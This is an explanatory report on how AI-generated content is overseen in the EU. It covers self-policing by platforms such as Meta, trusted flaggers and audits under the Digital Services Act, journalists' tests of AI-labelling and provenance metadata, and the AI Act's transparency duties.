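# Independent Third Parties and Platform Self-Policing in the Oversight of AI-Generated Content

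## Who checks AI-generated content, and how to tell whether a check works

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has made or substantially altered. Some of it is illegal, some breaks the rules of the service where it appears, and much of it does neither. The companies that host or generate the material are mainly responsible for telling these apart. They write the rules, apply them with their own staff and software, and hear the complaints, which is called self-policing. Independent third parties now do parts of this work, above all in the European Union. These are bodies outside the company that find content, or judge or audit the company's decisions about it. Whether they are really independent and whether they improve oversight are separate questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the other.

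### Posts, answers and the jobs an outsider can do

A post and a chatbot's answer call for different kinds of oversight. When a user uploads an AI-made video to Facebook, the platform did not make the video, but it stores it and decides how widely to show it. The video has a link, so strangers can find it and report it. The person who posted it can complain if the platform takes it down. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system, usually in a private conversation that no one else sees. The same question may also produce a different answer an hour later, so a reviewer often has no fixed item to look up. Outsiders can more usefully test how often the system gives bad answers and what the company does about them. Once a user publishes an answer, reviewers can treat it like any other post.

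Outsiders can search a service for illegal material and report it, review and rule on moderation decisions that users think are wrong, or study the rules, software and staffing that produce millions of decisions. Skill at one of these jobs does not carry over to the others. An organisation that reports a thousand deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that falsely appear to show real people, places or events) may never learn why the platform's filter missed them, while studying the filter may not help an auditor get any deepfakes removed.

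### The Digital Services Act in outline

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law of 2022, sets rules for each of these jobs. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report a specific item as illegal, which the law calls sending a notice. Under Article 20, users of online platforms have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge about its decision, and the platform may not use software alone to settle the complaint. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified body outside court. Article 22 creates trusted flaggers, specialist organisations whose notices platforms must handle first.

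Very large services have heavier duties. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* gives the threshold as more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these services must assess the risks they pose, such as illegal content and harm to elections and minors (Article 34), and undergo and pay for an independent audit (Article 37). They must also take measures against the risks they identify (Article 35). One suggested measure is to prominently mark generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people or events and falsely appear authentic, but it does not include written text.

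In each member state, a national coordinator certifies the flaggers and dispute bodies. National authorities supervise ordinary services, while the Commission leads supervision of the very large ones and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. According to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, a running legal summary, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Articles 34, 35 and 37 cover search engines, but Articles 20 to 22 apply only to online platforms. ChatGPT must therefore be audited, but the designation does not by itself give users a dispute body to turn to about a bad answer.

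### Why leave the checking to companies, and why not

The simplest argument for self-policing is scale. Users of Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, produced hundreds of billions of items in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta removed less than 1% of them, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). No outside body could review more than a small fraction of that. A company's software can also act before anyone complains. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before any user reported them. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it also removed over 344,000 ads for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people.

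The company also has more access than an outsider. It holds the account histories, the deleted posts and, for a chatbot, the conversation logs and the model itself. Its engineers know the product well enough to change it. Meta attributed a fall in nudity on Facebook during the first half of 2026 to large language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. Only Meta could have deployed them, though an outsider could have recommended it.

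The first argument against platform self-policing is that enforcement can cost the platform money. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints articles based on internal Meta documents that Reuters reporters obtained. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It banned advertisers only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged likely scammers below that threshold higher ad rates. According to one document, in the first half of 2025 the team vetting suspect advertisers could take no action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million.

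Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective picture. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. His reply does not refute the statement of the manager overseeing the work, who wrote to colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

Commercial interest sometimes favours enforcement. In 2022 Meta told staff to focus on scammers posing as celebrities and big brands, because those scams upset advertisers and public figures, which threatened engagement and revenue. That priority helps a celebrity whose face appears in a deepfake more than it helps a private person.

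The documents also show what can happen without outside correction. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. When police in Singapore sent 146 examples of scams, Meta staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. According to an internal presentation, the rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", though Meta had written the policy itself.

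All this evidence concerns scams in general, with no separate figure for AI-generated ones. It also applies to AI-generated ads because they go through the same advertising system and vetting. A Reuters article in Carrier Management (2025) describes a flood of scam ads in Japan that included AI-made celebrity endorsements. Meta cut the number of offending ads, but it also tried to make the remaining ones less "discoverable" for Japanese regulators. It is less clear how far the evidence applies to chatbot answers, since the documents are about selling advertising.

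### Five questions about independence

An outside overseer can correct these failings only if it is free to rule against the company. How free it is depends on who appoints it, who pays it, who controls its access to evidence, who can end the arrangement, and whether its decisions are binding.

It matters who appoints an overseer because a company that picks its own can pick a lenient one. Under the DSA, national coordinators certify flaggers and dispute bodies. Article 37 lists conditions that auditing firms must meet but doesn't provide for an authority to certify them.

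Overseers often receive money from the companies they oversee, which does not by itself rule out independence. Platforms pay for their audits and bear much of the cost of dispute bodies. Independence depends on whether the overseer earns more by pleasing the platform. The DSA bars audit fees that depend on the result and bars dispute bodies from linking their members' pay to outcomes, but overseers may still want to please a platform so that it hires them again.

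Evidence is harder to secure. A flagger can see public posts, but a dispute body may need the platform to hand over a post that is no longer visible, and an auditor needs internal data. Even public data can be hard to get. The European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Platforms also design the channel through which complaints arrive. Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram used to take 11 to 20 clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), and the Commission had preliminarily found that users appealing a decision could not explain why. Meta has promised a two-click route and a text box for appeals. The Commission made those promises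 binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out. Until then, a low number of notices may reflect the difficulty of reporting as much as the amount of illegal content.

A coordinator can revoke a certificate after an investigation. A platform cannot dismiss a trusted flagger, but it can send the coordinator evidence of poor notices, and the flagger's status is suspended during any investigation that follows. In a voluntary scheme, the company can end the arrangement by letting the contract lapse.

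None of the DSA's three kinds of outsider (trusted flaggers, dispute bodies and auditors) can compel a platform to act. Platforms alone decide what to do with a flagger's notice, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. They must engage with dispute bodies in good faith but need not follow their decisions, according to the Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. A platform that rejects an auditor's recommendations must explain why in writing. Only courts and regulators can compel a platform to act, so an outsider's influence depends heavily on whether they take up its findings.

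The same questions apply to an overseer's ties with governments and industries. An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the company, industry or government it should be independent of. Article 22 requires independence only from platforms, and the Commission's list of flaggers includes Ireland's central bank.

### Measuring whether a check works

An independent overseer can still be useless, and six measures help show whether it is. The DSA's general reporting rules (Articles 15 and 24 of the Council of the EU text) require platforms to publish some information on four of them.

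| Measure | How to calculate it | What platforms must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct actions or notices, divided by all actions or notices | Accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |
| Coverage | Violating items that the check catches, divided by all violating items on the service | Nothing |
| Speed | Time from upload, notice or complaint to decision | Median times for notices, complaints and disputes |
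| Overturn rate | Decisions with which the reviewer disagrees, divided by decisions reviewed | Reversals after complaints; outcomes of disputes |
| Implementation rate | Reviewer's decisions that the platform carries out, divided by all the reviewer's decisions | Share of disputes in which the platform implemented the decision |
| Comparison | Outcome with the outsider, minus the likely outcome without it | Nothing |

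A flagger can have high precision but low coverage. Suppose 10,000 illegal items are online and a flagger sends 500 notices, of which the platform acts on 495. If the platform's judgement is sound, precision is 495 ÷ 500, or 99%, but coverage is 495 ÷ 10,000, or just under 5%. The flagger's annual report would look excellent even though 9,505 illegal items were still online. A flagger can also easily raise its precision by reporting only the obvious cases. Coverage is hard to estimate because someone has to work out how many illegal items were missed, usually by checking a random sample of content from the whole service.

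Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of removed content that actually broke the rules, and estimates it by having people relabel samples of removed items. The labels follow Meta's own policies, so the figure can't show whether a policy is bad. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta has also reported wrongful removals as a share of everything users produce, which came to less than 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but 0.1% of every hundred billion items is 100 million.

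A company can also make fewer mistakes by enforcing its rules less. In early 2025, after Meta stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations, it reported far fewer errors. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that over the same period, spam removals on Facebook dropped from 730 million to 366 million a quarter, and removals for hateful content reached their lowest level since 2018. The amount of bad content may also have changed, so fewer removals don't prove lower coverage, but they are a good reason to distrust an error count that comes without a coverage figure.

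Overturn rates mislead in a different way, because users choose which decisions to contest. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, users dispute 1,000 of them, and a reviewer reverses 400. The overturn rate is 40%, but the reversals are only 0.04% of all removals, and the platform's true error rate could be well above 0.04% or far below 40%. Implementation rates can mislead through their wording. Meta has said that it is committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it has answered from the Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its decisions. That 80% can include recommendations Meta is only exploring, so the true implementation rate may be a good deal lower.

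The most important measure, and the hardest to obtain, is a comparison with what would have happened without the flagger. If the platform's software would have caught 400 of the flagger's 495 items the same day, the flagger added 95. Those 95 might still be very valuable if they were the worst items or revealed a new kind of deepfake that the software could then be trained to catch.

Real comparisons are rare, but Meta's documents contain a rough one for an internal team. In the second half of 2024, a special anti-fraud group cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the group, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. These figures cannot isolate the group's effect, because around the same time Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies and shelved other anti-scam measures.

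## How well platforms label AI-generated content on their own

Missed labels are easier to count than missed illegal content, because anyone can make a video with an AI tool, post it, and check whether a label appears. Journalists have done this several times since October 2025, without needing the platforms' permission or data.

### From the generator to the viewer

A label usually starts in the tool that generates the content, which attaches provenance metadata, a signed record of the file's origin. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its records are called Content Credentials. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the record on a video from OpenAI's generator Sora. It included the phrases "Created using Generative AI"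 and "Issued by OpenAI". When a user uploads such a file, the platform's software can read the record and label the post.

The signature shows whether anyone has altered the record, but it can't stop anyone from deleting it. Platforms commonly make their own compressed copy of an upload, and the record disappears unless the software carries it over. Many generators therefore add an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound, which should survive compression and light editing. But a watermark generally needs its own detector. Google's detector looks for Google's watermark, SynthID, and Meta's looks for Meta's, Content Seal.

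If a file has no mark, a platform can use forensic detection, which looks for statistical traces of AI generation. In the EU's voluntary code for AI companies, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) judged these methods too immature to meet the EU's legal requirements. Otherwise, the platform has to rely on the person posting to disclose AI use. Instagram has tested a tag with which users can identify themselves as AI creators, but it works only if they choose to use it (EMARKETER, *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*), and people who post deepfakes to deceive others won't.

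Platform labeling can fail at several points. In October 2025, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post. Watermarks can also fail. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image (EBU, 2026). It also cites a July 2026 Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped, one of the most common edits people make before sharing a picture. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that platforms sometimes use provenance data internally without displaying it.

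### What happened when journalists posted AI-made files

For its first audit, published in October 2025, Indicator put up 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled content made with its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which poor coordination with other companies can't easily explain. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

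The same month, The Washington Post confirmed that one Sora video carried Content Credentials, then posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. Only YouTube added a disclosure, a notice reading "Altered or synthetic content" that didn't mention AI. Viewers had to open the video's description to see it. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials.

One video can't establish a failure rate, but the removal of the record on all eight platforms is strong evidence that other videos would lose it too, since upload software tends to treat similar files alike. Removing the record also hinders outside oversight in a way that a missing label does not, because a fact-checker who finds the post a week later has no record to inspect, even if the platform read it before deleting it. The Post disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI, but its article also criticised the gaps in OpenAI's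 own marking.

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It reports each platform's labeling rate in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, identified much of the reason for these rates in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

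| Platform | Share of test files labelled | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All files from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Files from OpenAI and Meta, not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | All files from OpenAI; missed Meta images |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta images |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some Meta images |

The cause was mostly a mismatch of formats. OpenAI and Google marked files as AI-generated in a C2PA record, while Meta used an older kind of photo metadata that IPTC maintains. LinkedIn read C2PA, and Instagram apparently read only the IPTC metadata. Pinterest read both but could not handle the more complex version of C2PA that Google used.

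The percentages depend on which generators the audit used. LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, so their score of 67% is about what one would expect if each generator supplied a third of the files. Both would have scored 100% on OpenAI files alone. The audit measured how well five platforms worked with three generators, so its rates can't be taken as the share of AI-generated content that goes unlabelled in an ordinary feed.

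AI Forensics, a research group, examined posts that real users had made. About half of the TikTok search results containing AI imagery had a label. On Instagram 23% did, but that was only three of 13 posts. Samples of this kind reflect what people actually post, but the researchers must judge for themselves what is AI-generated, and they may miss the most convincing fakes.

The journalists' tests probably overstate how well the platforms catch deception. The testers used files from well-known companies that have promised to mark what their tools produce, and they did not try to hide that the files were AI-made. A person spreading a political deepfake can choose a tool that adds no marks. The tests also covered only AI-made files, so they don't measure how often platforms wrongly label genuine photographs.

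### Why the platforms say it is hard

Platforms label a great deal of content. Meta's *Labeling AI content* reports that users saw the company's "AI info" label on more than 360 million pieces of Facebook content in 29 days of October 2024. No outsider could have labeled that much by hand. But without the total amount of AI-generated content on Facebook, the figure doesn't show how much went unlabeled.

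Labelling and detection have improved since the first tests. Every platform in Indicator's audit except Instagram labelled a larger share in March 2026 than in October 2025, and Google had begun to attach C2PA records more consistently. YouTube has since started to label AI videos automatically (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). In October 2025, OpenAI kept its Sora detector for internal use. The EBU reports that by summer 2026 Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all offered public detectors, and that OpenAI had adopted Google's watermark, though OpenAI's public tool could not yet check videos. It is impossible to tell how much of this the audits caused, because new laws in California and the EU were approaching at the same time.

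The companies attribute the remaining gaps to slow adoption and technical limits. A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption of Content Credentials "will take time". Meta told Reuters that heavy cropping can destroy its watermark, and TikTok warns that its detector may miss files that have lost their metadata. AI Directory's *Platforms label AI content but lack filters to hide it*, which summarises an article in The Verge, reports that Meta and YouTube have also labelled some human-made posts as AI. A platform that acts on weaker signals will catch more AI-generated content but will also mislabel more photographers' work.

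That argument supports caution with forensic detection, but it doesn't justify ignoring a signed record that identifies the file as AI-generated. Most of the failures in March 2026 were of this second kind. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they had the will. IPTC promotes these standards and so has an interest in their use, but the results support him, since LinkedIn labelled every file from two of the three generators. IPTC also recommends that generators write the information in both formats.

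### What Article 50 requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act has made part of this chain compulsory since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers, the companies that put AI systems on the EU market, must add machine-readable marks to the images, audio, video and text their systems generate, and make this content detectable as AI-generated. Systems put on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers of chatbots must also make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

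Deployers, meaning organisations and people who use AI professionally, must tell viewers when they publish a deepfake. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so a hidden watermark is not enough. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a lighter disclosure. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

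In the EU, platforms have no duty to mark or label AI-generated content when they only host what others have made. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that such a platform is not a deployer, though the Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The guidelines also exclude people who use AI in a purely personal capacity, and give the example of an individual who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media.

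If a hobbyist makes a deepfake of a politician and posts it on Instagram, the AI Act requires the company behind the generator to have marked the file, but it doesn't require anyone to tell viewers that the video is a deepfake. Whether a label appears depends on the platform, just as it did before August. The DSA may still require a very large service to act if such videos pose a serious risk, but labelling is only one of the measures it suggests. California has gone further. According to The Washington Post, a law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms to make any provenance information "conspicuously available".

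### The code of practice and the missing outside check

The code of practice explains how companies can comply with Article 50. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that sign must generally mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026) reads the metadata rule as one that only C2PA currently satisfies. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also have a way for their watermark detectors to work together, which could spare platforms from running every company's detector on every upload.

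Plain text is harder to label because it cannot carry metadata. The code therefore requires only a watermark for text, and exempts passages under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A short chatbot answer pasted into a post may reach readers unmarked. None of the journalists' tests covered text.

The code helps outsiders by requiring signatories to offer a free detector and to give trusted flaggers, fact-checkers, researchers and news media free access without volume limits. Its provisions for platforms are much weaker. It only encourages signatories that run a platform or search engine to preserve the metadata of AI-generated content, which all eight platforms in the Post's test failed to do. The European Commission (2026) reports that Google and Meta have signed the section on marking, which had 103 signatories by 18 November 2026. TikTok and Midjourney had not signed it by then.

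Under Bontcheva and colleagues' code, companies test their own marks and detectors, and no independent third party has to verify their work. They use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and they "may" bring in independent experts. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, asked for public reporting requirements while the code was still a draft. Under the final text, companies document how they comply and give that documentation to authorities that make a reasoned request.

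Regulators therefore enforce the rules after the product is already in use. National market surveillance authorities do most of this work, and the Commission's AI Office handles some systems, including those built into very large services. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The authorities will focus on whether companies that sign the code follow it, while other companies can expect more requests for information. The DSA's yearly audits, by contrast, take place whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

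Outsiders with no official role have also tested the new detectors. In August 2026, a month after the Reuters test of Meta's tool, Indicator and WITNESS examined thirteen companies with many users, including Google, OpenAI, Midjourney and the audio generator ElevenLabs. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of them appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator. California's law already applied to companies of this size. In the EU, systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, so the August results do not show that any of the seven had broken EU law.

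## Trusted flaggers under the EU's Digital Services Act

Trusted flaggers are specialists who report illegal content to platforms, which must handle their notices first. This content includes deepfake advertisements for fraudulent investment schemes, which are illegal and which platforms should take down even if they are labelled as AI-generated. National coordinators had certified 90 flaggers in 22 EU states by 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). The flaggers include child protection hotlines, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders, anti-piracy firms and a few financial supervisors.

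Trusted flaggers submit about 0.1% of all the notices that very large platforms receive, according to Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations. The case for giving their notices priority is that experts write them, so the platform can act on them faster and with fewer mistakes.

### From certificate to decision

An organisation applies for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator of the EU state where it is based. According to the European Commission, it must show that it has expertise in finding illegal content, is independent of platforms, and works diligently, accurately and objectively. The status is valid across the EU for every platform that Article 22 covers.

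The certificate also names the flagger's areas of expertise, and platforms' duty to prioritise its notices applies only in those areas. Ireland's central bank, for example, holds a three-year certificate for financial fraud and scams alone, according to *Trusted flaggers*, a page by the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. If the bank found a deepfake that incited racial hatred, it would have to report it as an ordinary user.

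Greece Fact Check, a non-profit organisation, reports in its *Trusted Flagger Report for the Year 2025* (2026) that the Greek coordinator certified it as a trusted flagger on 25 September 2024. Google recognised its status in February 2025 and Meta on 19 March 2025, so almost six months passed before it could use Meta's special channel.

Suppose its staff then find a Facebook ad in which a deepfake of a well-known Greek doctor sells an unlicensed medicine, a kind of ad they often came across. They save the evidence, identify the law the ad breaks, and send Meta a notice with the link. Meta alone decides what happens to the ad. It must decide "without undue delay", but the law sets no deadline in hours or days.

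Some platforms make that decision in two stages, according to the *Trusted Flagger Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) by ÖIAT, an Austrian institute that advises people about online fraud. The platform first checks the flagged item against its own rules and deletes it if it violates them. Otherwise, the platform checks the law of the flagger's country and, if the item is illegal there, blocks or restricts it only in that country. A deepfake that breaks Austrian law but no platform rule could therefore be blocked in Austria and stay visible in Germany. ÖIAT argues that checking platform rules first also conflicts with the duty to decide promptly.

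Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their notices at least once a year. A platform that reports a flagger to the coordinator needs evidence that the flagger submitted a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, according to the text of Article 22 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The flagger is suspended during the investigation, and the coordinator must let it respond to the findings before revoking its status, as the Belgian regulator BIPT explains in *What are they?*.

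Platforms and flaggers disagree about how much proof a platform should have to supply before a flagger is suspended. The internet industry association eco, in its *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026), wants to leave the detailed assessment to the coordinator. Euroconsumers wants coordinators to give flaggers time to explain themselves the first time a concern arises. A low standard of proof would make it easier to stop careless flaggers, but it would also help platforms sideline flaggers they don't want, since suspension comes before anyone has established a fault.

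### Misleading but legal

Flaggers may report only illegal content, meaning content that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. Much misleading AI-generated content breaks neither. A fake picture of a flooded city, or a video of a minister giving a speech that never took place, can deceive many people without being illegal. A missing label doesn't make a hobbyist's video illegal either, since the AI Act's disclosure duty covers only professional use. A flagger could argue that a professional's unlabelled deepfake is illegal content, but nobody could have tested this argument during the period covered by the annual reports for 2025, because the duty had not yet begun.

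Greece Fact Check's experience suggests that a trusted flagger can do little about content that is merely false. Its certificate covers "negative effects on civic discourse and elections" as well as scams. It reported disinformation to Meta, including state propaganda, but Meta took no action, and it sent fewer of these reports as the year went on. Meta may have been right that the posts were legal, and in most cases fact-checkers later reviewed the claims under a separate Meta programme.

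Answers in private chatbot conversations are even further out of reach, because flaggers never see them.

Platforms also run their own priority channels, which can cover legal content that breaks the platform's rules. A study that the Commission published in May 2026 found 47 voluntary schemes for trusted flaggers, of which platforms ran 31, civil society organisations 12 and governments four (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). The schemes most often dealt with intellectual property, cyber violence (including violence against women) and the protection of minors. Meta's Trusted Partner programme and YouTube's Priority Flagger programme accept organisations with expertise in any area of the platform's policies.

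The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026) used interviews, desk research and available statistics. A count of schemes shows that the DSA added a public certificate to a practice that platforms already controlled, but it doesn't show how many notices pass through the schemes or how often platforms act. Platforms often chose their partners by reputation, and no coordinator has to approve the choice. An organisation that wants a platform to remove a misleading but legal deepfake still depends on a channel that the platform can close.

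### Unpaid work, ten links at a time

*There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) examines what the role involves day to day. In October 2025, the researchers emailed all 46 certified flaggers. They interviewed eight people from seven organisations for about an hour each. Seven people from five of those organisations then joined a 90-minute online workshop, where nobody disputed the themes the researchers had drawn from the interviews. The researchers did not speak to platforms or regulators.

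Certification had brought more work but no funding to cover it. One organisation spent six to seven months and more than 200 working hours on its application alone, and shares the flagging among "whoever has time". Another had no budget for DSA work, so an employee did it on top of other duties. Besides sending notices, staff have to save screenshots, note when the platform confirms receipt, check whether the item is still up, and record all of this for the annual report. Greece Fact Check also receives no payment for flagging and takes the staff time from its other projects.

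Some organisations, such as copyright bodies that charge film companies for membership, can cover the cost of flagging from fees, but victims of deepfake scams seldom have an organisation to pay on their behalf. The kinds of illegal content that flaggers report may therefore depend on who can afford to look for it. Euroconsumers says that consumer organisations are only marginally represented among flaggers, though it has an interest in seeing more of them certified.

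Every platform also has its own form. One interviewee could report at most ten links at a time, through a page that expired after an hour. Another said that Meta accepted 20 links per report, whereas it used to respond to reports that the organisation sent by email. One platform required a personal phone number to open an account. Ordinary users face similar differences. Das NETTZ (2025), a German organisation that counters online hate, found that the reporting process differed across all very large services, and that people who sent a legal notice often had to supply personal data or confirm additional statements.

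The seven organisations that answered the email may not represent all 46, and those with complaints had more reason to reply. But other flaggers describe the same obstacles. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) has had to use a form with room for only ten entries, according to heise online's *The Trusted Flagger system still has issues*.

Such limits make it hard to report advertising that software produces in bulk. Greece Fact Check found one page that had created 11,000 ads in a week. At 20 links per report, listing them all would take 550 reports. Greece Fact Check therefore asked Meta to examine whole pages and their advertising history, and Meta removed some of the pages. However, ÖIAT found that platforms tend to leave up pages, profiles and channels that people use for illegal purposes if the page itself contains nothing illegal.

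The Commission's draft guidelines recommend dedicated reporting channels and an interface through which flaggers' software could send notices directly. eco objects that the DSA requires neither and that both would burden platforms. eco is right that Article 22 prescribes no particular form, but the article does require platforms to take the technical and organisational measures needed to give flaggers priority. A form limited to ten links seems unlikely to do that for an organisation with thousands to report. Lina Ehrig of vzbv wants the guidelines to set clear requirements, and heise online points out that EU product safety law already prescribes online interfaces.

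Public data does not make up for the lack of a common system. Platforms must explain their removals in a public EU database, and Sekwenz and colleagues showed their interviewees the entries for trusted flaggers' notices. One interviewee saw perhaps fewer than ten entries for an organisation that had sent dozens of notices. Some suspected that platforms were recording these removals as breaches of their own terms instead of as illegal content. ÖIAT's account of how platforms check notices makes this plausible, but nobody in the study could confirm it. Until someone explains the mismatch, the database doesn't reliably show what flaggers achieve, and most of the evidence has to come from the flaggers' own annual reports.

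### Takedown rates from 45% to 99.8%

Debunk.org, a Lithuanian non-governmental organisation, sent Meta 1,468 reports on fraudulent and illegal Facebook advertising from April to December 2025. Meta acted on 1,465 of them (99.8%), according to Debunk.org's *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work*. Meta removed 26,255 pages and about 5.9 million ads as a result.

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations reported fake shops, unsafe products and false health claims on 13 platforms between June and December 2025, and the platforms deleted about half of the items, according to its *Trusted flagger* (2026). Some platforms replied late or not at all. Facebook took seven days to react to an ad from a supposed animal sanctuary selling "handmade" cow-shaped shoes for €25, which were available on Temu for €3. AliExpress deleted nothing after three reports, including one about a children's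 toy banned in the EU.

Other flaggers' results fall between these two or slightly below both. One of these flaggers is Point de Contact, a French hotline for illegal content, whose figures appear in Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*.

| Flagger | What it reported in 2025 | Taken down |
|---|---|---|
| Debunk.org | Scam, gambling and medical ads on Facebook | 99.8% of reports |
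| Point de Contact | Illegal content of many kinds | 97% of items |
| Greece Fact Check | Mostly scam ads on Facebook and Instagram | About 90% of reports |
| vzbv | Breaches of consumer law on 13 platforms | About half of items |
| ÖIAT | Scams, hate, insults and privacy violations on five platforms | 45% of items |

The rows do not all count the same thing. Greece Fact Check sent Meta 778 reports containing 6,621 links, and 697 of the reports (about 90%) led to a removal. If Meta removed only some of the links in a report, the share of links removed would be lower.

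The kind of content probably explains more of the gap than the flaggers' skill does. Debunk.org looked for pages that broke Meta's Community Standards, mainly through fraud, so Meta only had to enforce its own rules. ÖIAT found that platforms quickly delete links to phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords, but often leave up photographs that violate a person's right to their own image. To judge those photographs, a platform has to weigh one person's interests against another's. Point de Contact's results also vary by type of content. Platforms removed 99.88% of the child protection material it reported but, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*, only 64% of intimate images shared without consent. None of these figures separates AI-generated images from real ones. Still, they suggest that a flagger's notice is less likely to get a humiliating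 deepfake of a private person removed than a scam that uses a bank's logo.

Debunk.org's 99.8% takedown rate measures how often Meta agreed with its notices, although Debunk.org treats it as proof of "a consistently high level of accuracy". A platform can be wrong in either direction. AliExpress rejected or ignored a report about a banned toy, so the takedown rate was zero although the flagger was right. A platform that deleted everything a flagger sent would produce a rate of 100%, even if a tenth of the items were legal. Such over-removal is a central concern in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, an article in Internet Policy Review. To measure accuracy, someone independent of the flagger and the platform would have to check a sample of notices against the law. Debunk.org's examples, such as fake doctors and fake Interpol refund offers, look plainly fraudulent, so there is little reason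 to think that many of its notices were wrong.

The rate also doesn't measure coverage, since the 5.9 million ads that Meta removed could be most of the illegal ads in the EU or a small part of them. Advertisers also often return after a removal. Greece Fact Check saw Meta delete individual ads while the same pages went on publishing similar ones, and one of Sekwenz and colleagues' interviewees described large pages that had returned after three removals.

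A takedown can also come too late to protect anyone. The ads in the Interpol refund scam often ran for only 6 to 15 hours, while Meta took an average of 75.4 hours to decide on Debunk.org's reports, and almost 14 days in the slowest week. At that pace, many of the ads would have stopped running before Meta removed them, though closing the pages behind them could still prevent new ones. Flaggers at the workshop also disagreed about whether to measure the delay from when they submit a report or from when the platform confirms receipt.

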